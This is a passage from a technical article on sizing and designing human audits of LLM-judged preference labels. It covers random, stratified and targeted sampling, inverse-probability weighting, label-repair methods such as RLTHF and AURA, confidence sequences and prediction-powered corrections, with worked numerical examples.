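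The rule of three gives the sample size needed to rule such failures out. If failures occur at a rate *q*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent audits is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean audit, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 clean audits, the failure rate could still be 1%, or 1,000 labels in the health dataset. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean audits. If the auditors find one failure, they need about 4,700 audits to rule out the same rate, because the numerator of the bound rises from 3 to about 4.7.

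The approximation is inaccurate for small datasets because they contain so few failures. In 2,000 pairs, a failure rate of 0.1% means two failed labels, and auditors would have to check about 1,550 pairs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

### Separate guarantees for each topic

An overall average can hide topics on which the judge does badly. If the developer wants agreement on each of 50 topics to within 5 points, at 80% agreement, every topic needs its own sample:

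$$50 \times \frac{1.96^2\times 0.80\times 0.20}{0.05^2} \approx 50\times 246 = 12{,}300$$

The same precision takes 246 audits for the dataset as a whole. If the 100,000 health pairs divide evenly into 50 topics of 2,000, reaching that precision in every topic takes about 11,000 audits, even after the finite-population correction. A developer who spreads 300 audits evenly over the topics gets six for each, with a margin of error of about 32 percentage points per topic.

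Even 12,300 audits do not guarantee that all 50 results are right. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate, so two or three of the 50 probably will. A simple way to get 95% confidence in all 50 at once is to allow each interval only a 0.1% chance of missing. This takes 693 audits per topic, or about 34,650 in total. Few developers will do that many audits, and it makes more sense to reserve separate guarantees for the few topics where bad labels would do the most harm.

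Some researchers size audits by group. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models follow the norms of research integrity, reports an audit of 1,000 responses, 200 from each of five ways of phrasing the request. Three people labelled each response. They agreed least with the LLM judges, and with each other, on responses to covertly worded requests. At 80% agreement, 200 responses give a margin of error of 5.5 percentage points, which is small enough to find a group with serious problems.

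### What reported audits can show

Researchers who publish preference datasets usually check a few dozen to a few hundred pairs. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) generated Chinese preference data across university subjects and had three PhD students label pairs from 300 random prompts. *COIG-P* reports that two postgraduates checked 240 pairs. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) built a set of grammatical corrections and showed 100 pairs to four annotators. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) checked 150 pairs of transcripts from customer-service agents, in a dataset meant for testing LLM judges rather than for training.

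The table counts only the audited pairs that are relevant to the labels the researchers kept. The intervals are Wilson intervals calculated from the reported results, except for PADMÉ, which reports its own. The last column shows the failure rate that an audit of the same size could rule out if it found no failures.

| Audit | Pairs in the dataset | Relevant audits | Agreement | 95% interval | Failure rate a clean audit could exclude |
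|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 261,874 | 300 | 79%, 84% and 89% with the three annotators | 74–83%, 79–87% and 85–92% | 1% |
| *COIG-P* | 1,006,946 | 240 | 91% | 87–94% | 1.2% |
| Ryu and colleagues | 2,400 | 31 | 77% | 60–89% | 9% |
| Chang and colleagues | 1,000 | 104 | 85% | 76–90% | 3% |

The *COIG-P* audit covered 0.02% of its dataset and the grammar audit covered more than 1%, yet the *COIG-P* interval is about a quarter as wide as the grammar interval. None of the four audits could rule out a failure rate of 0.1%.

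Only 31 of the 100 pairs in the grammar audit test the training labels against a human consensus. Ryu and colleagues kept a pair for training only if three LLM judges chose the same winner, and half of the audited pairs were ones they had discarded. The annotators reached a consensus on 31 of the 50 retained pairs, and the machine label matched it on 24. That result is compatible with an agreement rate anywhere from 60% to 89%. Any certificate should also mention the 19 pairs without a consensus, which make up 38% of the retained sample.

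In the *TaP* audit, the difference between student auditors is a bigger problem than sampling error. GPT-4, which labelled the dataset, agreed with one student on 79% of pairs and with another on 89% of the same pairs. Tripling the sample would narrow the confidence interval around each figure but wouldn't close the gap between the students.

The *COIG-P* figure is an average over six domains with 40 audited pairs each. Mathematics scored 85% and chat 95%, but with so few pairs the intervals run from 71% to 93% and from 84% to 99%, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Chat makes up 70% of the dataset. Weighting the domains by size raises the average to about 93% but widens its margin of error from under 4 points to about 5, because most of the estimate then depends on the 40 chat pairs.

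Chang and colleagues deserve credit for publishing intervals, but the people checked only pairs from first attempts. When two filtering models rejected a pair, the system generated a new one for the same task, up to twice. These retries supplied 230 of the 1,000 pairs in the finished dataset. The 85% may not apply to them, because their tasks had already failed the filter at least once.

Small audits can still reveal large differences. In the same study, people agreed with 88 of the 104 labels the filter kept (85%) but only 22 of the 46 it rejected (48%). A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the filter was clearly helping. For grammar, people agreed with 24 of the 31 labels kept and 11 of the 19 rejected, which is too few labels to settle whether people agree more often with those the filter keeps.

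Other audits are even harder to interpret as certificates because of what the researchers sampled or showed to people. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), an early machine-labelled dataset, GPT-4's labels matched the majority of three annotators on 68.6% of 400 pairs, ties included, but only 100 of those pairs came from *UltraFeedback*. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 96% agreement between a person and GPT-4o on 50 pairs. The person did not see GPT-4o's labels, but the researchers chose only pairs to which GPT-4o had given different scores, which excluded machine ties. For *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026), annotators confirmed about 98% of the labels in 200 random scenarios, but they could see the labels as they judged.

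Liu and colleagues drew a larger random sample, 500 items, for Skywork-Reward-V2. People checked machine-written descriptions of the pairs, such as the type of task and how controversial it was. They agreed with the machine on whether a task was objective 87.4% of the time, with a margin of error of about 3 points. They did not check which response was better.

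## Which labels to send to people

The sample sizes so far assume a random draw, in which every pair is equally likely to reach an auditor. A random draw measures a dataset well but improves it slowly. If a judge agrees with people on 85% of pairs, auditors who check 1,000 random pairs will confirm about 850 labels and change about 150. A developer who mainly wants better labels would rather send people the pairs the judge probably got wrong. The auditors then find more mistakes, but the share of mistakes in their sample no longer estimates the share in the whole dataset.

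Sampling schemes differ in how they set the audit probability, the known chance that a given pair goes to a person:

- Random sampling gives every pair the same audit probability.
- Stratified sampling divides the pairs into groups, such as topics or levels of machine confidence, and draws at random within each group.
- Targeted sampling favours the pairs that look most doubtful, and often takes them straight from the top of a ranking.
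- Adaptive sampling changes the audit probabilities as human labels come in.

### One audit, two disagreement rates

Suppose a developer has 100,000 machine-labelled pairs, and the judge's confidence is low on 10,000 of them. The developer audits half of the uncertain pairs and 1% of the rest. People disagree with 40% of the uncertain labels and 12% of the others. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is common.

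| Group | Pairs | Audited | Disagreements in the audit | Disagreements in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| The rest | 90,000 | 900 | 108 | 10,800 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,900 | 2,108 (35.7%) | 14,800 (14.8%) |

The raw audit shows about 36% disagreement, more than twice the true 14.8%. With a 75% agreement threshold, the developer would reject a dataset whose labels match people's 85.2% of the time. An audit that favours easy pairs understates disagreement and can pass a bad dataset.

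Inverse-probability weighting removes the distortion. Each audited pair counts as many times as there are pairs it stands for, which is one divided by its audit probability:

$$\hat d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{audited}} \frac{D_i}{\pi_i}$$

*N* is the number of pairs in the dataset, πᵢ is the audit probability of pair *i*, and *Dᵢ* is 1 if the person disagrees with the machine and 0 otherwise. A disagreement on an uncertain pair counts 1/0.5 = 2 times, and a disagreement on any other pair counts 1/0.01 = 100 times. The weighted total is 2,000 × 2 + 108 × 100 = 14,800 disagreements, or 14.8% of pairs.

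The weighted estimate is right on average but not very precise, with a margin of error of 1.9 points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 900 audits of the confident pairs. Those audits found 108 disagreements, a count that will often vary by 10 in either direction by chance. Each disagreement counts 100 times, so a shift of 10 moves the estimate by one percentage point. A plain random sample of about 1,320 pairs would have given the same margin with less than a quarter of the labels.

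The same 5,900 audits can be spread in other ways:

| How the developer spreads 5,900 audits | Raw disagreement | Margin for the whole dataset | Disagreements found |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 14.8% | ±0.88 points | 873 |
| 847 uncertain, 5,053 from the rest | 16.0% | ±0.84 points | 945 |
| 5,000 uncertain, 900 from the rest | 35.7% | ±1.9 points | 2,108 |
| 1,000 at random, then 4,900 uncertain | 35.7% | ±2.2 points, from the random part | 2,108 |
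| All from the uncertain pairs | 40.0% | none | 2,360 |

The second row shows the best allocation for measurement. It uses Neyman allocation, a standard survey sampling rule that sets each group's audit rate in proportion to the standard deviation of its results. For a disagreement rate *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.49 for the uncertain pairs and 0.32 for the rest. The best audit rate for the uncertain pairs is therefore about one and a half times the rate for the others. The original plan used fifty times the rate, which makes sense only for repairing labels.

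The design in the fourth row is probably the most practical compromise. The developer draws 1,000 pairs at random, reports the agreement rate on those alone, and uses the other 4,900 labels on doubtful pairs. This finds as many bad labels as the weighted design, and the published rate needs no weights. An inspector would only have to check that the 1,000 pairs were drawn at random. The rate describes the labels before the repairs, so it slightly understates the quality of the final dataset.

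### Pairs with no chance of an audit

Weighting cannot account for pairs that had no chance of being sent to a person. In the last row of the table, people check only uncertain pairs, and the raw disagreement rate is 40%. Correct weighting gives 4%, because the formula counts the 4,000 disagreements among the uncertain pairs and none among the other 90,000. Both figures would be the same whether the judge was wrong on 2% or 60% of those 90,000 pairs, so the true rate could be anything from 4% to 94%.

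*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what the audited labels prove by themselves from what the random draw adds. In the main example, the 5,900 human labels show disagreement on at least 2,108 pairs. Nobody has looked at the other 94,100, so without the random draw the disagreement rate could be anywhere between 2.1% and 96.2%. The draw justifies the much narrower estimate of 14.8%, give or take 1.9 points.

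Developers can accidentally give some pairs a zero audit probability. They might remove very long conversations before sampling because reading them takes too long, or let auditors skip pairs in languages they don't know. An auditor who picks suspicious-looking pairs by hand causes a related problem, because nobody can say what chance the other pairs had of being chosen.

Very small audit probabilities also cause problems. If a pair has a 0.01% chance of an audit, it counts as 10,000 pairs when drawn, so one disagreement adds ten percentage points to the estimated disagreement rate for 100,000 pairs. A sensible plan therefore sets a minimum audit probability. The developer also has to fix and record each probability before the person answers. The probability can depend on the judge's confidence and on earlier audit results, but never on the person's answer for that pair.

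### Grouping by confidence

A model's reported confidence is an obvious way to form groups, though models are often overconfident. On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images, Choi and colleagues found that all eight models they tested were overconfident on average, one of them by 59.6 percentage points. They show that this does not invalidate a stratified audit. The auditors draw at random within each confidence group, and the estimate weights each group's result by the group's share of the dataset:

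$$\hat\theta = \sum_{j} \frac{N_j}{N}\,\hat\theta_j$$

Here *Nⱼ* is the number of items in group *j* and θ̂ⱼ is the accuracy the auditors found there. The reported confidence only sorts the items into groups, so labels reported as "90% sure" need not be right 90% of the time. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the grouping doesn't help, but the estimate is still sound.

How the developer divides the audits among the groups matters much more. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice exam, by revealing the official answers to a sample of questions. The model's true accuracy was 80.54%. With 200 audits split equally among the confidence groups, the estimate's typical error was 4.56 percentage points. Giving each group audits in proportion to its size cut the error to 2.46 points, and an ideal Neyman allocation cut it only slightly further,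 to 2.41.

A simple random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points. Dividing the 200 audits among the confidence groups in proportion to their size was therefore about as accurate as 250 random audits, a modest saving. Dividing them equally was only about as accurate as 75, because most answers fell into a few large groups and most of the audits went to small groups that hardly affect the total. A developer who reviews the same number of pairs at every confidence level can easily get a worse estimate than a simple random sample would give.

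This experiment tested whether exam answers were correct, but preferences have no official answer key. The formula still applies to preference pairs, because a label either agrees with the auditor or doesn't, but the size of the saving may differ.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether a second model could take over the auditing. People still have to label answers to measure how often the second model accepts correct ones and how often it accepts wrong ones. On MMLU-Pro, this arrangement needed fewer human labels than direct random auditing in only 6 of 56 pairings of models, and on MMMU-Pro in none. Even these counts overstate the benefit, because they leave out the work of finding enough correct and incorrect answers to test the second model on. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct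 audit. GPT-5.5 is usually right, so a model that accepts nearly all its answers can have high accuracy while catching few mistakes.

### Finding and repairing doubtful labels

RLTHF, a method that Xu and colleagues developed at Microsoft, is an example of targeted sampling for repair. After the small check of easy pairs mentioned earlier, it uses the same reward model, trained on the machine's labels, to score each pair by subtracting the labelled loser's reward from the labelled winner's.

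A large positive difference means the reward model's scores strongly support the label. A difference near zero usually means the model detected nothing in the two responses that separates winners from losers. A clearly negative difference means the label contradicts the pattern in the rest of the dataset. Xu and colleagues plot the pairs in descending order of this difference, which gives a curve with two bends. Labels are mostly right before the first bend, the "elbow", and become much less reliable after the second, the "knee". Both bends are only rough boundaries.

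Xu and colleagues use a program to flip the labels at the very bottom of the curve without human review, because they expect those labels to be consistently wrong. The cut-off is the reward difference at the elbow with its sign changed, so if the elbow is at +2, they flip every label with a difference below −2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model gives the rejected response in such a pair at least an 88% chance of being the better one. Human review starts with the pairs just above the cut-off, where the reward model's preference is weaker. Xu and colleagues then train a new reward model on the corrected labels and the machine labels that are probably right, and repeat the process.

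Xu and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations compared by people for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. They report that 6–7% of the human labels were enough to make the labels on both datasets about as accurate as full human annotation. Random review alone could not achieve this. If a machine labels 78% of pairs correctly, replacing a random 7% of its labels with human ones fixes 7% of the mistakes and raises accuracy to about 79.5%. The rest of the improvement has to come from choosing the right pairs, the automatic flips, and what the reward model learns from the corrections.

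The 6–7% is safest to read as a share of labels. Both datasets already had human labels, and Xu and colleagues used human preferences for whole datasets to mark machine labels right or wrong along the curve. In an experiment like this, a researcher can look up the human answer instead of asking anyone, so the figure is a poor guide to how long new annotators would take, particularly on pairs chosen for being difficult.

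The method leaves large gaps when used for certification. No person reviews the flipped labels, and the only human check on the apparently safe ones is the small early sample from the top of the ranking. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that sample contains fewer than 100 pairs, too few to rule out a 3% error rate among similar labels. The ranking also depends on the labels it is supposed to test. If the judge always prefers longer answers, so will the reward model, and many of the judge's mistakes will appear near the top with large positive differences. Auditing a few hundred randomly chosen labels from the finished dataset would expose this at little extra cost.

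### Human labels that direct machine labelling

Liu and colleagues used targeting differently for Skywork-Reward-V2. In the first phase, the reward model's mistakes on human-labelled pairs determined which pairs language models labelled next. If *p* is the probability that the reward model gives to the response people preferred, the number of similar pairs to fetch is

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5\end{cases}$$

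where the brackets mean rounding up. A pair the reward model got wrong brings in eight new ones, a pair it got right with 60% confidence brings in four, and one it got right with 90% confidence brings in one. Several language models then voted on the label for each new pair, and the researchers randomized the order of the two responses to limit position bias.

Each human label therefore influences many machine labels, which may help explain why careful annotation improved the reward models so much. The human labels do not give an agreement rate for the dataset, because Liu and colleagues chose the first pairs for quality and diversity, and the fetched pairs come disproportionately from the reward model's weak spots. In the second phase, which covered about 97% of the pairs, the preference labels had no chance of being audited. The random check of 500 items covered only descriptions of the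 pairs, so it cannot make up for the missing audit of preference labels.

Liu and colleagues ran one more human check after every round of the first phase, using a separate set of human-labelled pairs. They used the scores only for reference and continued the process whatever the scores were, so by the standard of the earlier sections this check provided verification but had no authority.

### Spreading a few corrections

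Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, try to get even more out of each human label. For every pair, their method estimates the probability that the judge's choice matches the human one, and it reverses the choice if the estimate falls below one half. It works in rounds:

1. A fixed reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, and the method subtracts the loser's list from the winner's.
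2. A small neural network learns from the pairs people have checked, and from its own most confident estimates, which of these differences go with agreement.
3. Uncertain pairs take on some of the evidence from similar pairs with reliable labels. Pairs that resemble confirmed choices get a higher estimate, and pairs that resemble known mistakes get a lower one.
4. The method scores the unchecked pairs and sends the top ones to people. A pair scores highly if its estimate is near one half, if its label should teach the network a lot, or if it is unlike the pairs people have already checked. Evidence it received in the previous step also raises its score.

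Zhang and colleagues tested AURA on comparisons from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two public collections with human preferences, so existing labels again supplied the human answers. For coding questions, they compared it with four standard methods that had about six times as many human labels:

| Judge | Pairs | Judge alone | After AURA | Best of the four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2,949 | 63.9% | 67.2%, with about 101 human labels | 63.2%, with 590 |
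| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8,884 | 53.7% | 77.7%, with about 279 human labels | 59.2%, with 1,777 |

The GPT-5.4 result is less impressive than it looks. A gain of 3.3 points on 2,949 pairs means about 97 more correct labels, and people checked about 101. If the score includes the pairs they checked, which seems likely from the definitions, direct corrections may explain a good part of the gain. Even a random 101 pairs would contain about 36 mistakes, and correcting them would add 1.2 points.

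Accuracy rose by 24 points in the Qwen result, which direct corrections cannot explain because 279 labels are only 3% of the pairs. The human labels must also have improved accuracy on pairs that nobody checked. But the judge's accuracy was close to chance at the start, and the five runs differed by almost ten points, so a developer could not count on the same improvement.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, AURA gained 3.33 points when it sent doubtful pairs to people and 2.80 when it sent random ones. When Zhang and colleagues left the network untrained, random selection did better, with a gain of 2.59 points against 1.17 for targeted selection. Spreading the evidence mattered far more than choosing which pairs to send. Without that step, the method reversed more than 2,000 labels and accuracy fell below the judge's own.

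Repair methods can therefore damage a dataset. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues also found that "corrected" labels were worse than the originals when right and wrong labels were hard to tell apart and the data had many dimensions. The pairs AURA sends to people can't reliably reveal this damage, because AURA takes them from the top of a ranking and most other pairs have no chance of selection. A developer who uses such a method should keep a random sample of human labels out of the repair process and measure how well the dataset agrees with it before and after repair.

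### Letting the judge abstain

A developer can reject doubtful labels instead of repairing them afterwards. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) introduced a version of this with a statistical guarantee. A judge model gives a verdict only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise passes the pair to a stronger model. If no model is confident enough, the pair gets no verdict, and a labelling project could send it to a person.

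The developer sets the threshold using a calibration set, a random sample of pairs that people have labelled. Suppose 500 of these pairs fall above a proposed threshold, and people disagree with the judge on 60 of them, or 12%. The exact binomial upper limit on the disagreement rate, at 95% confidence, is about 14.7%, so the developer can promise at least 85% agreement on the pairs the judge accepts. That guarantee would no longer hold if the developer tried twenty thresholds and kept the best. A safe procedure is to start with the strictest threshold, relax it in a fixed order until one fails the test, and use the last one that passed.

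The guarantee is valuable, but it covers only the average agreement across accepted pairs. In the example of 100,000 pairs, the judge could accept the 90,000 high-confidence pairs at 88% agreement and send the other 10,000 to people. The accepted labels would still contain 10,800 disagreements, or 73% of those in the original dataset. A topic with 2,000 accepted pairs could have only 50% agreement and lower the overall figure by less than a percentage point.

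The guarantee also assumes that future pairs resemble the calibration pairs. If the developer adds a new source of prompts or changes the policy that writes the responses, the old threshold may no longer achieve 85% agreement. A guarantee can also be valid but too weak to be worth much, because people choose the target and could pick one that is easy to meet, such as 60% agreement.

### Checking the results as they arrive

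Human labels usually arrive over days or weeks, and somebody will look at the running agreement rate before the audit is finished. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate at one planned look. The chance that at least one interval misses rises with each further look, reaching about 19% over ten evenly spaced looks.

Sequential acceptance plans solve this for a yes-or-no decision. A confidence sequence also estimates the true rate. It gives an interval at each look, and there is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate, however many looks there are. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines a confidence sequence with adaptive sampling.

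The method treats each possible agreement rate as a claim to bet against. Take the claim that the judge agrees with people 90% of the time. A gambler who thinks this is too high starts with $1 and bets on every audited label. If the person agrees with the judge, the gambler's money is multiplied by 0.9, and if the person disagrees, by 1.9. When the claim is true, the bet is fair:

$$0.9\times 0.9 + 0.1\times 1.9 = 1$$

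Someone who makes only fair bets and can never go into debt has at most a 5% chance of turning $1 into $20. So if bets that would be fair at 90% agreement turn $1 into $20, the developer can rule out 90%, however often anyone checked along the way. If true agreement is 80%, the money grows by about 4.5% per label on a typical run and reaches $20 after roughly 70 labels. The confidence sequence contains every agreement rate that such bets have not yet ruled out. Gao and colleagues average over many betting strategies because nobody knows in advance which stake will work best.

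### Why a biased judge does not invalidate the audit

Gao and colleagues use the outputs of cheap language models to predict the human result for each pair, and then correct the predictions with the audited labels. For a pair with prediction *f*, human result *Y* and audit probability π, the basic contribution to the estimate is

$$f + \frac{R}{\pi}\,(Y - f)$$

where *R* is 1 if a person audits the pair and 0 if not. Suppose the models predict 0.9, meaning that the person will very probably agree with the judge, but in fact the person would disagree, so *Y* is 0. The audit probability is 10%. Nine times out of ten, nobody checks the pair and it contributes a misleading 0.9. One time in ten, somebody does, and it contributes 0.9 + 10 × (0 − 0.9) = −8.1. The average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−8.1) = 0, which is the right answer.

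The same cancellation happens with any prediction, however bad, as long as the developer knows the audit probability and it is above zero. A biased judge widens the interval but does not make it wrong. Gao and colleagues tested this on simulated data by shifting all three judges' scores upwards, making their errors highly correlated, and having them all fail together on about 8% of items. In each case, the intervals contained the true value at least as often as they should.

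They also tested different audit rates on simulated streams of 10,000 items. The table gives the full width of an ordinary 95% interval, calculated once at the end, for random auditing and for their adaptive method. The last column shows how often the adaptive interval contained the true value over 500 repetitions.

| Audit rate | Human labels planned | Width with random audits | Width with adaptive audits | Adaptive interval correct |
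|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 7.4 points | 7.0 points | 94.6% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 5.2 points | 4.9 points | 95.6% |
| 15% | 1,500 | 4.2 points | 3.9 points | 94.8% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 3.7 points | 3.4 points | 95.4% |

All four audit rates gave valid intervals, so the choice among them depends only on how precise the answer must be. Tripling the labels from 500 to 1,500 cut the interval width by slightly less than half. Adaptive auditing saved about 10–15% of the human labels, a much smaller effect than changing the audit rate. Gao and colleagues report that the confidence sequences also stayed valid at 5%, 10% and 15%, with larger relative savings over other methods at the lower rates.

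Being able to stop at any time loses more precision than adaptive auditing gains. At the 20% rate, the average confidence sequence ended 5.4 points wide, compared with 3.4 for an ordinary interval calculated once. By the margin-of-error formula, an ordinary interval would be 5.4 points wide with only about 40% as many labels. A developer who can commit to a sample size and wait until the end to check the results should use an ordinary interval.

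Allowing early stopping requires a similar increase in labels on real preference data. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with human votes on about 62% of 10,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. To estimate this rate with an interval 10 points wide, their method needed about 870 human labels, and the best competing method that also allowed early stopping needed about 1,100. A single random sample of fixed size would need about 360.

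Gao and colleagues prove that, when the aim is measurement, the best probability of auditing a pair is proportional to the standard deviation of its human result, given everything known about the pair beforehand, subject to the floor. This is Neyman allocation applied to individual pairs instead of groups, and the method learns the allocation from earlier audits. On simulated data, it needed 10.4% fewer labels than random auditing. Auditing pairs on which the judges were undecided did about as well as random auditing. Auditing pairs on which the judges disagreed with one another did markedly worse, because judges can disagree about a pair whose human result is easy to predict and agree on one that divides people. For measurement, a developer with no earlier human labels to learn from may as well choose pairs at random.

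The guarantee depends on a stable stream of pairs and error-free human labels, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. The developer partly controls stability. If the developer rewrites the judge's prompt halfway through an audit, the running estimate mixes the agreement rates of two judges, so the audit has to start again for the new one.

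## Using audited labels to correct the rest

A developer can use the audit to accept or reject the judge's labels according to an agreement threshold. It can instead use the audit to estimate how far those labels differ from human ones, and subtract the difference. This needs no threshold, because a worse judge makes the corrected result less precise but doesn't bias it. Gao and colleagues correct an agreement rate this way, and the same method works for other averages, and even for the loss a policy is trained on.

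### Correcting an average

Suppose the developer of the 100,000 health pairs wants to know how often people prefer the longer of the two answers. The judge prefers it in 69% of all pairs. People label 1,000 random pairs, with these (invented) results:

| | Judge prefers longer | Judge prefers shorter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer longer | 515 | 35 | 550 |
| People prefer shorter | 165 | 285 | 450 |

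On these pairs the judge chose the longer answer 68% of the time and people chose it 55% of the time, so the judge overstates the preference for length by 13 points. Subtracting 13 points from 69% gives a corrected estimate of 56%.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Let *M* be the machine label and *H* the human label, each equal to 1 for the longer answer and 0 for the shorter. With *N* pairs, of which people audit *n*, the estimate is

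$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all pairs}} M_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{audited}} (H_j - M_j)$$

This is the formula that Gao and colleagues use, with the machine label as the prediction and the same audit probability for every pair, so a bad judge again does not bias the result. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance as

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(M)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(H-M)}{n}$$

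With 100,000 machine labels, Var(*M*)/*N* is negligible, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the audited differences. The margin of error in the example is 2.7 points, compared with 3.1 for the 1,000 human labels alone. A weaker judge can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. This happens when agreement is below 75%, if people and the judge each choose the longer answer half the time.

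The remedy is to rely on the judge only partly, by taking a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain human one. The best weight depends on the correlation *r* between human and machine labels. In the example it puts about 64% of the weight on the corrected estimate, which gives 55.6% with a margin of 2.5 points. When machine labels vastly outnumber human ones, the best weight makes each human label worth

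$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

ordinary ones. For balanced labels, where people and the judge each pick both options equally often, *r* is twice the agreement rate minus one.

| Agreement rate | Correlation *r* | What 1,000 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 1,040 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 1,190 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1,560 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2,780 |

When labels are unbalanced, the agreement rate is a poor guide to these savings. Suppose people prefer the more cautious answer in 90% of pairs, and the judge picks it in a random 90% of pairs. They agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs, yet *r* is zero and the machine labels add nothing. Dorner and colleagues prove that such cases exist at every agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%. They also show that a judge with 80% agreement can misstate an average by up to 20 points in either direction, which is a good reason to correct the judge's averages before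 reporting them.

### Correcting with the judge's error rates

Epidemiologists have a different correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets it out for LLM judges. Let *q*₁ be the judge's accuracy on pairs where people prefer the longer answer, and *q*₀ its accuracy on the others. In the example, *q*₁ is 515/550, or 94%, and *q*₀ is 285/450, or 63%. If people prefer the longer answer in a share θ of pairs, the judge will choose it in a share

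$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

With *p* at 69%, this gives 57%. The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Here it is 0.57, so an error of one point in *p* becomes an error of 1.8 points in the answer. If it were 0.1, the error would be ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore warns that the correction is unstable when the judge is weak. It also notes the advantage that a developer can in principle measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for several models. This works only if the judge makes the same errors on every model's responses, which a judge that favours answers resembling its own probably won't do.

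*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge's error rates to test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. Suppose the limit is 25%, and the judge flags 90% of real failures and 10% of good responses. The judge would flag 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 30% of responses from a model exactly at the limit. To allow for sampling error, the developer sets the cut-off for passing below 30%. With 10,000 machine labels, 100 human labels (25 of them failures) and a 5% risk of passing a bad model, the cut-off is about 25% of responses flagged. A model needs a true failure rate below 18.8% to have a better than even chance of passing. With the 100 human labels alone, it would need a rate below 17.9%, so adding 10,000 labels from a fairly good judge raises this threshold by less than one percentage point.

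Most of the allowance for error comes from estimating the judge's error rates on only 100 responses. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their test has less statistical power than prediction-powered methods, but they accept this because the developer can see from the error rates what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

Another way to cope with a small audit is to rule out implausible error rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) restrict the rates to a 75% interval calculated from the human labels, which adds some bias but reduces variance. They report a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when they set separate ranges for different levels of judge confidence. The largest gains came when human labels were scarce.

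### Planning the human sample

Kim uses prediction-powered reasoning to plan a study in two stages, in which an LLM rates every item and people rate a random subset. The researcher starts with *n*\*, the number of human ratings that would be enough without an LLM. If the LLM rates *N* items and people rate a share π of them, the study matches that precision when

$$\frac{1}{n^*} = \frac{1}{N}\left[1 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}(1-R^2)\right]$$

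Here *R*² is the squared correlation between the human ratings and the predictions made from the LLM's ratings. Solving for the number of human ratings, *n* = π*N*, gives

$$n = \frac{n^*(1-R^2)}{1-R^2\,n^*/N}$$

In Kim's example, the researcher wants the precision of 200 human ratings and *R*² is 0.70. This takes 65 human ratings if there are 2,000 LLM ratings, or 93 if there are only 400. It always takes at least 60, however many items the LLM rates.

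An *R*² of 0.70 is optimistic for preference labels, because it means that human and machine labels agree 92% of the time when the labels are balanced. At 78% agreement, the rate Lee and colleagues found for summaries, *R*² would be about 0.31, and the researcher would need about 142 human ratings instead of 65. Kim warns that a small pilot study can overestimate *R*². If the true value were 0.5, the 65 ratings would be only as precise as 126 ordinary ones, instead of 200.

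The formula also extends to groups with different sampling rates. Kim considers 1,000 items in two equal groups, one with an *R*² of 0.8 and the other with 0.3. The smallest design that matches 200 human ratings has people rate 33 items from the more predictable group and 61 from the other, 94 in total. A plan with 150 and 45 also reaches the target but needs about twice as many ratings. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 102, so the ideal allocation saves only eight ratings. Kim finds savings of up to 12.9% when the groups' *R*² values are 0.8 and 0.1, and barely 2% when they are 0.6 and 0.3.

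### How much a judge can save

Developers often want to use an older model to judge a newer and better one. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

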